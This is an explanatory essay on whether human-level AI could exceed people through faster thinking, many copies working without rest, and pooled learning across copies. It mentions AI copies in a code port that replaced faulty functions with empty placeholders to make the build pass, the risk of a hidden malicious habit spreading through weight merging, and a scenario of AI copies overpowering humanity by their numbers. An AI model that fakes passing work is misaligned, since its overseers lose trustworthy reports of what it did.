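However fast it thinks, Bostrom's emulation cannot make the teacup land any sooner. The same goes for a chemical reaction, a growing crop or a reply from a customer. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that when one part of a job speeds up, the parts that don't speed up limit the gain. If a share *p* of the job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

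1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with 90 spent thinking and 10 waiting for experiments. If the researchers think 100 times faster, the thinking takes 0.9 weeks and the waiting still takes 10. The project then takes 10.9 weeks, which is 9.2 times faster, and waiting grows from 10 to 92 percent of the total. Faster thinking alone can't make the project more than 10 times faster, because the 10 weeks of waiting would remain.

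| Share of the project that is thinking | Overall gain if thought is 100 times faster | Overall gain if thought is 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.98 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 9.2 times | 9.99 times | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 50 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| 99.9 percent | 91 times | 909 times | 1,000 times |

Speed therefore helps far more in some fields than in others. Pure mathematics gains a lot from it, since mathematicians rarely have to wait for anything except colleagues. A drug trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, whoever designs it.

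Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same, but a fast thinker would probably reorganise it. With years of subjective time to plan each experiment, researchers might need fewer of them. If better planning cut the waiting in the example from 10 weeks to 5, the project would be 17 times faster rather than 9.2. Yudkowsky thought that people waste most of what they could learn from an experiment, and this is the part of his argument that survives the objections to his story. But planning can reduce the number of experiments only so far, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the ones that remain.

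Even a limited gain could be dangerous in some fields. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of runaway growth in AI, warns that even a linear speed-up might make AI research dangerously fast. At ten times the present pace, regulators would have about five weeks to respond to a year's worth of progress.

### Does longer thinking make up for less ability?

A faster mind gets more thinking done before a deadline. Developers can give a language model the same advantage by letting it reason longer before it answers. Experiments with longer reasoning are therefore the closest thing to a test of Vinge's claim.

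Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, gave a language model extra computation on competition mathematics problems. On problems the model could already sometimes solve, the extra computation could make it outperform a model 14 times its size, but it helped very little on the hardest problems. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, kept a model reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 50 to 57 percent and then levelled off. Inserting the word too often made the model loop repetitively, much as Vinge predicted for minds that run too long.

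Longer reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) tested models on easy questions with irrelevant details added. For example, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, when the question also included an irrelevant probability. Several models made more mistakes the longer they reasoned, because they tried to use the irrelevant information.

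More recent systems have made better use of long budgets. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) increased its progress by up to 59 percent, and the institute saw no sign of a plateau. But progress rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each further gain of the same size required another tenfold increase in tokens.

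Using a newer model helped much more than increasing the token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Even if GPT-4o had gained 59 percent from every tenfold increase in tokens, which is a generous assumption, it would have needed about 6,000 times the budget to catch up. So extra time can make up for a lack of ability to some extent, but even modest gains take far more time, and it works best on problems that the system can almost solve already.

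These experiments may understate how much speed would help a system that reasons as people do. In *RE-Bench* (2024), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, such as making code run faster. It collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but gained much less from additional time.

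That comparison is out of date, because the agents ran on 2024 models that later systems have far surpassed. The 32 hours were also a total across separate attempts, so METR did not observe anyone thinking about one task for that long. But the result suggests that human thinking had some quality that made extra hours more useful, and that the models of the time lacked it. A capped system with this quality would benefit more from a speed-up than those models would have.

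METR's later work on time horizons comes close to measuring a fixed-time cap. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A developer who wanted to cap a system at one expert working day would not have needed to limit any model in 2023, but would have needed to limit this one.

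METR's measure is mostly limited to software tasks that a program can score, and its current tasks cannot give reliable values above 16 hours. A model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work. The model itself usually works for much less time than the horizon. The growth in the horizon comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show what extra time would do for any one of them.

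A long horizon need not mean high intelligence either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that time horizons can rise to infinity without other measures of intelligence following. A bookkeeper who catches all her own mistakes could keep a firm's accounts for thirty years. Her horizon for bookkeeping would have no upper limit, but she might still be unable to follow a page of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

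## How much do many copies working without rest add?

A capped system can do more work than a person even if it thinks no faster, because it doesn't need to stop. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so one copy that runs continuously works about 4.4 times as many hours. For much the same reason, a hospital needs four or five nurses to keep one post staffed day and night.

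A copy gets the full 4.4 only if it always has something to do, and it won't if it has to wait until morning for its manager's answer. Users can fill such gaps by running several copies at once. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the heaviest 1 percent of daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of work a day on Codex, its coding agent. Fitting that into 24 hours takes at least three agents running at once for part of the day.

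### How many copies could run?

The number of copies that can run at once is the available computing power divided by what one copy needs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this calculation in his 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* to show that AI systems no smarter than people could threaten humanity through numbers alone. He imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. Working round the clock, they would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees.

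He adapted his figures from a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, but assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. Her estimate would give 30 million copies for the same amount of training compute.

The same division works for existing chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of these. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, enough for ten copies at Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each one needs. That makes 160 million copies worldwide and up to 40 million at the three companies. These are upper limits, since chips rarely reach half their rated speed and the companies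 also need them to train new models.

All of this depends on a guess about how much computing power a human-level mind needs. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of Epoch AI instead based their count on the tokens that models produce. They concluded that OpenAI could deploy tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. When they divided OpenAI's computing power by 10¹⁵ calculations a second, an estimate for the human brain, they got about 100,000 workers, some 500 times fewer. *Counting AGIs* points out that if human-level AI is expensive to run, its invention might change almost nothing at first.

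Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page projected in October 2026 that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once with the most capable models, or billions with efficient open ones. This estimate covers every buyer's chips, so no single company could run that many.

The number of copies would probably grow faster for a capped system than for an uncapped one. Epoch AI reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Developers of uncapped systems spend much of the savings on making their models more capable. A developer who keeps ability fixed could spend all of the savings on copies, and after two years the same budget would pay for about 170 times as many. But Epoch AI measured the decline on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and costs may fall more slowly for long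 office projects.

Operators can also use computing power to run copies faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. A million copies at that speed would do as many hours of thinking as 50 million at human speed, but the faster copies would probably get a lot more done.

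### Why copies get in each other's way

Suppose a person needs an hour to find a fact on the internet. *Superintelligence 5* observes that someone ten times as fast would need six minutes, while ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one, because most of them would look in the same places.

Economists who study research often describe this loss with an exponent, λ (lambda). The output of *N* copies working side by side is proportional to *N* to the power λ. If λ is 1, every extra copy adds as much as the one before, and if λ is 0, extra copies add nothing. At 0.5, it takes four times as many copies to double the output. Speed has no such exponent, because a faster copy doesn't have to share its work with anyone. If each copy works *s* times as fast as a person, output is proportional to

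*s* × *N*^λ

The table compares two ways of doing 10,000 hours of thinking every hour. Its figures are multiples of what one copy produces at human speed.

| λ | 10,000 copies at human speed | 100 copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 320 |

Working without rest has the same effect as working faster. At λ = 0.5, a copy that works 4.4 times as many hours produces 4.4 times as much, while running 4.4 times as many copies produces only 2.1 times as much. The advantage of speed shrinks when copies have to wait for experiments or customers, as Amdahl's formula shows.

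Nobody has measured λ for human-level AI, and it must vary a lot between tasks. Copies that answer unrelated customer letters hardly affect one another, so λ is close to 1. For writing one good novel, λ is probably close to 0, because each chapter depends on the ones before it.

Duplicated effort lowers λ most obviously when people race for the same prize. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* noted that Francis Crick and James Watson were racing scientists around the world to find the structure of DNA, and thought that anyone with the right tools would have found it within a few months. If so, the competing teams together brought the discovery forward by only a few months.

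The work of communicating grows faster than the number of workers. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 10,000 workers form about 50 million. Companies deal with this by having managers pass on summaries, which takes time and loses detail.

Copies of one mind also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose many copies each estimate what a bridge will cost, and their employer averages the estimates. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then *N* copies are worth only

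*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent estimators. With a correlation of just 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth slightly less than ten independent people, and no number of copies can ever be worth more than ten. A workforce copied from a few hundred exceptional people, as Hanson expected, would be especially prone to this. Developers could reduce the correlation by training copies differently or choosing more varied originals, but then some of the copies would no longer come from the best mind available.

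### Do more scientists make more discoveries?

The number of scientists has grown enormously since 1800, so the history of science offers some evidence about λ. Phil Goetz, another commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, argued that this growth has made almost no difference. He compared four lists of important advances with the number of scientists, and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, which would leave total output roughly unchanged. He thinks the bottleneck is how many new results a scientific community can take in.

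Goetz had not published this analysis, and his measure probably understates modern science. Anyone who compiles a list of great advances has limited space and may give each century a similar share, however much scientists discovered in it. Another commenter asked whether science would keep its present pace if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s. Goetz's argument seems to imply that it would, which is hard to believe.

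His critics thought that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries first. One critic worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which led to a Nobel Prize, involved little more than putting a flake on a surface, attaching wires and taking measurements. A few years later, a publishable experiment might need two sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, perfectly clean, with wires in exact positions.

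The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published better data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years for decades, but they found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, the growth that a given amount of research produces has halved about every 13 years.

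This counts against Goetz's claim that extra scientists accomplish nothing, because chip progress would presumably have slowed without them. But it also makes large numbers of copies a less promising way to speed up science. λ describes how much researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that each researcher achieves less as a field advances, which could happen even if nobody duplicated anyone's work. A million new copies would face both problems, because they would get in each other's way immediately and, by solving the easier problems sooner, would leave harder ones for the following year.

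But if Goetz is partly right about attention, copies could help with that too. Human scientists can't read most of what their colleagues publish, but a developer could assign thousands of copies just to read it.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Experiments with AI models give more direct evidence about parallel work, although none of the models tested had a human-level cap. The simplest method, repeated sampling, lets a model attempt a problem many times and keeps any answer that works. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested this method on real software faults. A coding model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, it fixed 56 percent at least once. So 250 times the work fixed about 3.5 times as many faults, equivalent to a λ of about 0.23.

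Even that gain requires a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, such as a program's own tests. When Brown and colleagues had no automatic check, they took the most common answer or used another model to score the answers, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred attempts. Adding more copies to a vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make.

### When teams of agents help

Agents can also divide a task instead of each attempting all of it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63 percent on average, compared with 35 percent for a single agent. One agent could look for news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations,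 and the coordinator combined their findings.

On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Across all the tasks, including those outside Minecraft, teams scored an average of 0.3 percent below single agents.

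Larger teams used more of their budget on communication. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning rounds grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. A single agent took about seven rounds, and the fitted curve predicts about 157 for a team of ten. On a fixed budget, each agent has little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. The limit varied, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on one task with seven agents.

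Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that teams help on tasks where a single agent succeeds less than about 45 percent of the time, and hurt above that. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Their team of agents had one to talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy. On average, the team scored 28 percentage points below a single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

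Yang and Shi acknowledge that they built a rather poor team. The planning agent never saw a description of the database tools, and when the database agent was told to change records, it failed to follow the instructions exactly about three-quarters of the time. A better-designed team might have done much better. But human teams often benefit from their members' different knowledge, and three copies of one model have the same knowledge whatever their roles. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of written skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens, at least until the library contains too many skills that are easy to confuse.

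These studies mostly test whether a fixed amount of computing power accomplishes more when used by one agent or split among several. That matters when chips are scarce. A developer with millions of idle chips would use a team of agents even if the team wasted most of the chips, provided it finished sooner.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the software engineer Jarred Sumner described a much larger job that did divide well. He used copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner used about 50 workflows, in which some copies wrote or repaired code and others reviewed it. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies each, and they produced about 1,300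 lines a minute.

Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He put the cost of using Claude at around $165,000, based on Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner's figures allow a rough estimate of λ. Three engineer-years in 11 days is the pace of about 100 engineers. Sixty-four copies working at an engineer's pace, day and night and without getting in each other's way, would match about 280 engineers. Comparing the two paces gives a λ of about 0.75. But Claude writes code much faster than an engineer, and if each copy worked at five times an engineer's pace, λ would be only about 0.36. The estimate also depends on Sumner's guess about the three engineers, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

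Few large jobs suit parallel work as well as this one. Copies could translate most files separately by following a written guide, and Bun already had tests with more than a million checks. The copies still got in each other's way. Two minutes into the full run, one copy set aside unsaved changes in the shared files, another brought them back and a third wiped them. Sumner had to ban the commands they used. He couldn't give each copy its own set of files, because the disk would have filled up. When he asked the copies to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders.

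According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, writing the code took about two days, which left most of the 11 days for making the program compile, run and pass its tests. Sumner spent much of that time reading the workflows' output and correcting their instructions. If every 64 copies needed that much attention, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need nearly five million supervisors.

Two other copies reviewed every line before it was added. Sumner showed them only the change, without the author's reasoning, and told them to assume it was wrong. They caught serious errors, so copies can find at least some of each other's mistakes. But 19 known faults got through, most of them from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a check that always runs in Zig disappears from the finished Rust program, along with a step the program needed. The author and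 the reviewers may have shared a blind spot, though the tests missed these faults too, and a human translator could easily have made the same mistake.

Sumner has since fixed all 19. Willison (2026), an independent developer, inspected Anthropic's Claude Code and concluded that the new version of Bun was running inside it on millions of devices. For most of the port, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models of its time. Sixty-four copies of a system capped at the level of a competent engineer might have divided the work just as well, but might have needed far longer to get the program running.

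## Can copies pool their experience and pass the limits of any one human?

The copies of Claude that translated Bun divided up a large job, but unlike human engineers, they did not get better at the next job by doing this one. A language model stores what it knows in its parameters, or weights, which developers normally stop changing before they release it. If copies could keep learning and combine what they learned, they might come to know far more than anyone can learn in a lifetime, even if each learned no faster than a person.

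### Hinton's and Patel's arguments

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made this argument when he left Google in 2023. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he compared copies with identical weights to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

Hinton (2023) explained in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* why people cannot pool their experience directly. What a brain knows is tied to its own particular cells, so nobody can copy it into another brain. A student has to imitate what the teacher says and does, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Digital copies all run exactly the same model, so they can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. According to the abstract of his 2025 *Richard Gregory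 Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, digital minds are millions of times better than people at sharing information.

That figure describes how much the copies can transmit, not how much they learn. In a clip transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weights. A spoken sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits. But a copy that answers customers' letters all day doesn't learn a trillion bits, so little of that exchange can be new knowledge. Hinton's examples, GPT-4 and Gemini, also shared knowledge this way only during training. The copies that later served users did not learn from one another.

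Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Deutsch, extended the argument to copies at work in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thought AI systems were hard to use as employees mainly because they couldn't keep improving on the job, an ability called continual learning. Once developers solved this, he argued, copies throughout the economy could learn different jobs and "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thought this AI might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even without better algorithms.

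Patel's argument also applies to human-bounded AI, since each copy only has to learn as well as a person does. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human for any white-collar work.

### Ten thousand years of experience in one year

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a system capped at the level of a competent radiologist, and each copy reads 10,000 scans in a year. The developer then merges what the copies have learned. The merged system draws on 10,000 years of practice, or 250 careers of forty years each.

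Pooling experience helps most with rare diseases. If a disease appears in one scan in 100,000, a human radiologist working at the same pace as one copy would see it about four times in a forty-year career. The copies together read about 250 careers' worth of scans in a year, so they would see it about 1,000 times. But a human would see about 4,000 cases of a fracture that appears in one scan in a hundred, so the other 249 careers would add very little.

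Patel expects diminishing returns of this kind. In a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he says that each of the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed. The reply there was that many jobs have a long tail of unusual cases. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argues that people underrate how much learning is specific to one job. A copy that learns which of its hospital's scanners blurs the left edge of the image has learned something useless in another hospital.

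Ten thousand copies working for a year would miss things that one radiologist would learn in 10,000 years. No copy can build on another's discoveries until the developer merges what the copies have learned, though merging every week would largely solve this. Even with weekly merging, no copy would find out within that year what happens to a patient five years after a scan.

### Averaging copies that stay close together

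Developers have a reliable way to pool learning during training. They give every copy the same weights but different examples. For each weight, a copy works out how a small change would affect its error, and the full set of these results is called a gradient. The developer's computers average the gradients and then change the weights of every copy in the same way. If the old weights are *w*, the average gradient is *g* and the step size is η (eta), the new weights are

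*w* − η*g*

The copies stay identical, so the result is the same as if one copy had calculated its gradient from all the examples. But the copies have to communicate after every step, and each example needs a measure of error. A copy that reads radiology scans may not have that measure until a biopsy result arrives weeks later.

Google researchers wanted phones to learn together over slow connections. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, let each phone take many steps alone before a server averaged the results, a method they called federated averaging. If phone *k* has *nₖ* of the *n* examples and ends up with weights *wₖ*, the server sets the shared weights to

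(*n*₁/*n*)*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)*w*₂ + … + (*nₖ*/*n*)*wₖ*

For example, suppose a weight starts at 0.50. One phone changes it to 0.56 after 300 examples, and another changes it to 0.48 after 100. The server averages the two values, counting the first three times as much because it came from three times as many examples, and sets the weight to 0.54. It then sends this back to both phones, and the next round begins. With this method, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than with gradient averaging, though adding more phones helped less and less beyond a certain point.

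The method depends on the copies starting with the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. The average of the two networks performed badly when they began from different random weights, but did much better than either network when they began from the same ones. The server also needs to average more than once. If it averages only at the end, the combined model may in the worst case be no better than one that a single phone trained alone. Merging the radiology copies once a year is therefore riskier than merging them often.

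### Merging copies that have learned different jobs

In Patel's scenario the copies learn different jobs, so their weights move further apart. Researchers can still combine them by subtracting the original weights from each specialist's weights and adding the differences back to the original model. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, write this as

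*W*₀ + λ(α₁Δ*W*₁ + α₂Δ*W*₂ + … + αₙΔ*Wₙ*)

Here *W*₀ is the original model, Δ*W*₁ is what the first specialist changed, and the other symbols set how strongly to apply each change. (This λ has nothing to do with the one for parallel work.)

Training different specialists often changes the same weight in opposite directions, which is called interference. If training in mathematics raises a weight by 0.3 and training in programming lowers it by 0.3, averaging the two changes gives zero, and what both specialists learned there is lost. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) measure interference as the variance of the specialists' changes, which is 0.09 in this example. They merged a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist, both made from a 7-billion-parameter model, and then devised a repair that removes the changes most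 likely to be noise.

| Test (percent correct) | Mathematics specialist | Programming specialist | Simple merge | Repaired merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 84.4 | 81.8 | 22.0 | 81.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 53.6 | 41.4 | 5.8 | 30.2 |
| Programming | 34.1 | 59.8 | 13.4 | 51.2 |

The simple merge lost most of what either specialist could do. The repair recovered much of it, but the repaired model was still worse than the better specialist on every test, and worse than both at competition mathematics. Lee and colleagues claim only that repaired merges stay about as good as the original model. That avoids the simple merge's large losses, but the aim of pooling experience is a model better than the original.

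Most merges don't collapse. Of the 22 combinations that Lee and colleagues tried, 15 were harmless. They also calculate a score from the weights, and a higher score means a greater risk of collapse. The score flagged five of the seven bad merges in advance, with no false alarms. In specialists they built for Japanese and biomedicine, it grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training. At that rate, copies that learn separately for 100 times as long would have about ten times the score.

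Even harmless merges may gain very little. Hitit and colleagues took 12 publicly available specialist versions of each of four models and merged them in random groups of 2 to 12. Only the simple method above reliably beat the original model, generally by less than 1 percent on average. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains fall roughly as 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of specialists, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. The error also had a floor, which was lower for larger models. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may also keep its accuracy while its stated confidence becomes misleading.

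The best results come from specialists that researchers prepare for merging. Hitit and colleagues used specialists that nobody had designed to fit together, whereas *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adapted five specialists, in skills such as programming, mathematics and safety, to interfere less with one another. The best merged models averaged 102.9 and 104.6 percent of the specialists' own scores. So one model can combine five skills with no loss on average, although it may still score lower on some of them. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and a dozen specialists is far fewer than 10,000.

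### Learning after release

Weak merging doesn't refute Patel, because a developer can train a single model on all the copies' records instead of merging their weights. An *AI 2027* co-author described this in a comment on Patel's essay. Developers would add a round of training on data from real jobs every week, and eventually every day. Since this is ordinary training, they could use gradient averaging, which already works.

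Such training can still damage what a model already knows. *Thomson* (2026), on keeping large models up to date, reports that they tend to lose particular abilities slowly and rarely collapse suddenly, as small networks used to. The slow loss is much harder to detect. A merged radiologist might improve at chest scans for months while getting slightly worse at wrists.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small language model. One test used facts from Wikipedia, some of which had changed between monthly snapshots. Self-distillation, which trains the weights while keeping the model's answers close to its previous ones, had been the best method for retaining three unrelated skills. But on this test, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct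 answers, was better at replacing old facts but worked poorly when the rewards were noisy. No method was good at everything. The comparison of all eight used only this model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger systems may behave differently.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has a company in this field, calls this kind of forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He may be right, but Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) still describes systems that write notes to themselves from one session to the next. Patel also acknowledges that pooling many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one user's set, though he expects developers to solve that too.

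The amount of computation learning takes matters as well as the method. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Patel's first essay that people learn much more from each experience than current models do. He estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ calculations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a brain, one such run would contain about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concluded that such a machine would almost immediately be vastly superhuman. But he also concluded that learning that much from each experience might need far more computation than a brain uses. In that case, Patel's superintelligence would arrive slowly.

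### Does pooling break the cap?

A fixed-time cap rules out the merged radiologist, since no reference human gets 10,000 years. If the cap allows unlimited time, much depends on memory, because a person who lived that long would see as many scans but forget most of them. If the copies learn different jobs, merging them produces the composite expert, and a cap at the level of one named person rules that out.

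Leahy gave a more fundamental reason to think that pooling would take copies past human limits, although he was explaining why he thought CoEm was possible. He said in the Clearer Thinking interview that people have to put their intuitions into language, which carries very little of what goes on in a brain, so human science has to proceed in steps simple enough to teach. A hive-mind species, or one whose children inherited all their parents' memories, would not have this restriction. Leahy thought it could make "crazy leaps of logic" that humans would find senseless and could not learn.

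Copies that merge their weights inherit each other's memories in much this way. Suppose the 1,000 patients with the rare disease all have the same faint shadow on their scans. If these cases are spread over 10,000 copies, hardly any copy sees more than one, so no copy can notice the pattern or describe it to the others. The merged system may still respond to the pattern, and neither the system nor its operators may be able to say why. It would then have an ability that no human had and no one can teach, even though every copy learned as a human would.

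Human doctors also have hunches they cannot explain, so perhaps the merged system only has better ones. In the experiments, merged models mostly did slightly better or much worse than the models that went into them, which is little sign of Leahy's leaps. But pooled training has already given language models knowledge that no person could acquire in a lifetime. Leahy planned to use such models for the intuitive parts of a CoEm, so a CoEm would contain much pooled experience before its first copy started work. A ban on merging after release would stop that experience from growing but would not remove it.

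Merging also makes testing harder. Patel points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that checks before release mean much less if the weights change every day. A user might also teach one copy a hidden malicious habit, which pooling could spread to all the others.

### Sharing text instead

A developer could keep the weights fixed and let copies share only what they can write down. After a difficult scan, a copy would add a note such as "this scanner produces a false shadow near the heart" to a common file for other copies to look up. Hospitals, courts and laboratories accumulate knowledge in much the same way. A person can read a note, trace it to the case behind it and delete it if it is wrong, which nobody can do with a lesson spread across billions of weights.

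However, the text is difficult to inspect at the scale of the example. If each copy reads and writes 40,000 tokens a day for 250 days, the 10,000 copies produce 100 billion tokens, or about 75 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 2,500 years of full-time work to read them all. A summary a thousandth as long would still take two and a half years. But because it is text, inspectors can search it and check samples.

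Written lessons improve performance on some tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gave a model with 32 billion parameters a playbook of advice from its earlier attempts at handling email. The model completed 46.5 percent of three-step jobs with the playbook and 32.4 percent without it. It failed almost every ten-step job either way.

Text did much worse when the lesson was hard to put into words. In another test, the smaller Qwen model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. A single report contains very little evidence, so the model had to gather faint patterns from many of them. The radiology copies would need to learn this sort of pattern. Both methods that rewrote the model's instructions made it worse at predicting future years, and one of them filled the instructions with generic financial advice. Self-distillation,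 which changes the model's weights, raised accuracy on future years from about 50 to 62 percent. Two other methods that changed the weights failed, so changing them did not guarantee success.

Patel illustrated the limits of text by imagining students learning the saxophone. Each student tries to play, makes a mistake, and leaves written instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. However many students add to the instructions, none will play well on the first attempt. In a discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a commenter suggested that a model could leave itself notes about where to look for a particular kind of bug. The reply was that this would not be enough for real continual learning. Both could be right, since it is easier to write down where to look for a bug than how to blow into a saxophone.

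Models are getting better at using notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up a note about an apple where it didn't belong, while Claude ignored it. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi argues that even models without continual learning could transform the economy, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. A text-only rule would probably make AI only slightly less useful in software engineering, where most knowledge is already written down. The loss would be much greater in radiology, sales or teaching, where practice matters more than instructions.

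Copies with fixed weights would be worse off than the members of a human institution. A junior doctor reads the textbook and then practises for years, which changes her brain, whereas practice would not change the copies' weights. A closer equivalent would let each copy learn from its own practice by updating its weights, but exchange only text with the others. Each copy would then have one working life of experience, and a person could read everything that passed between them.

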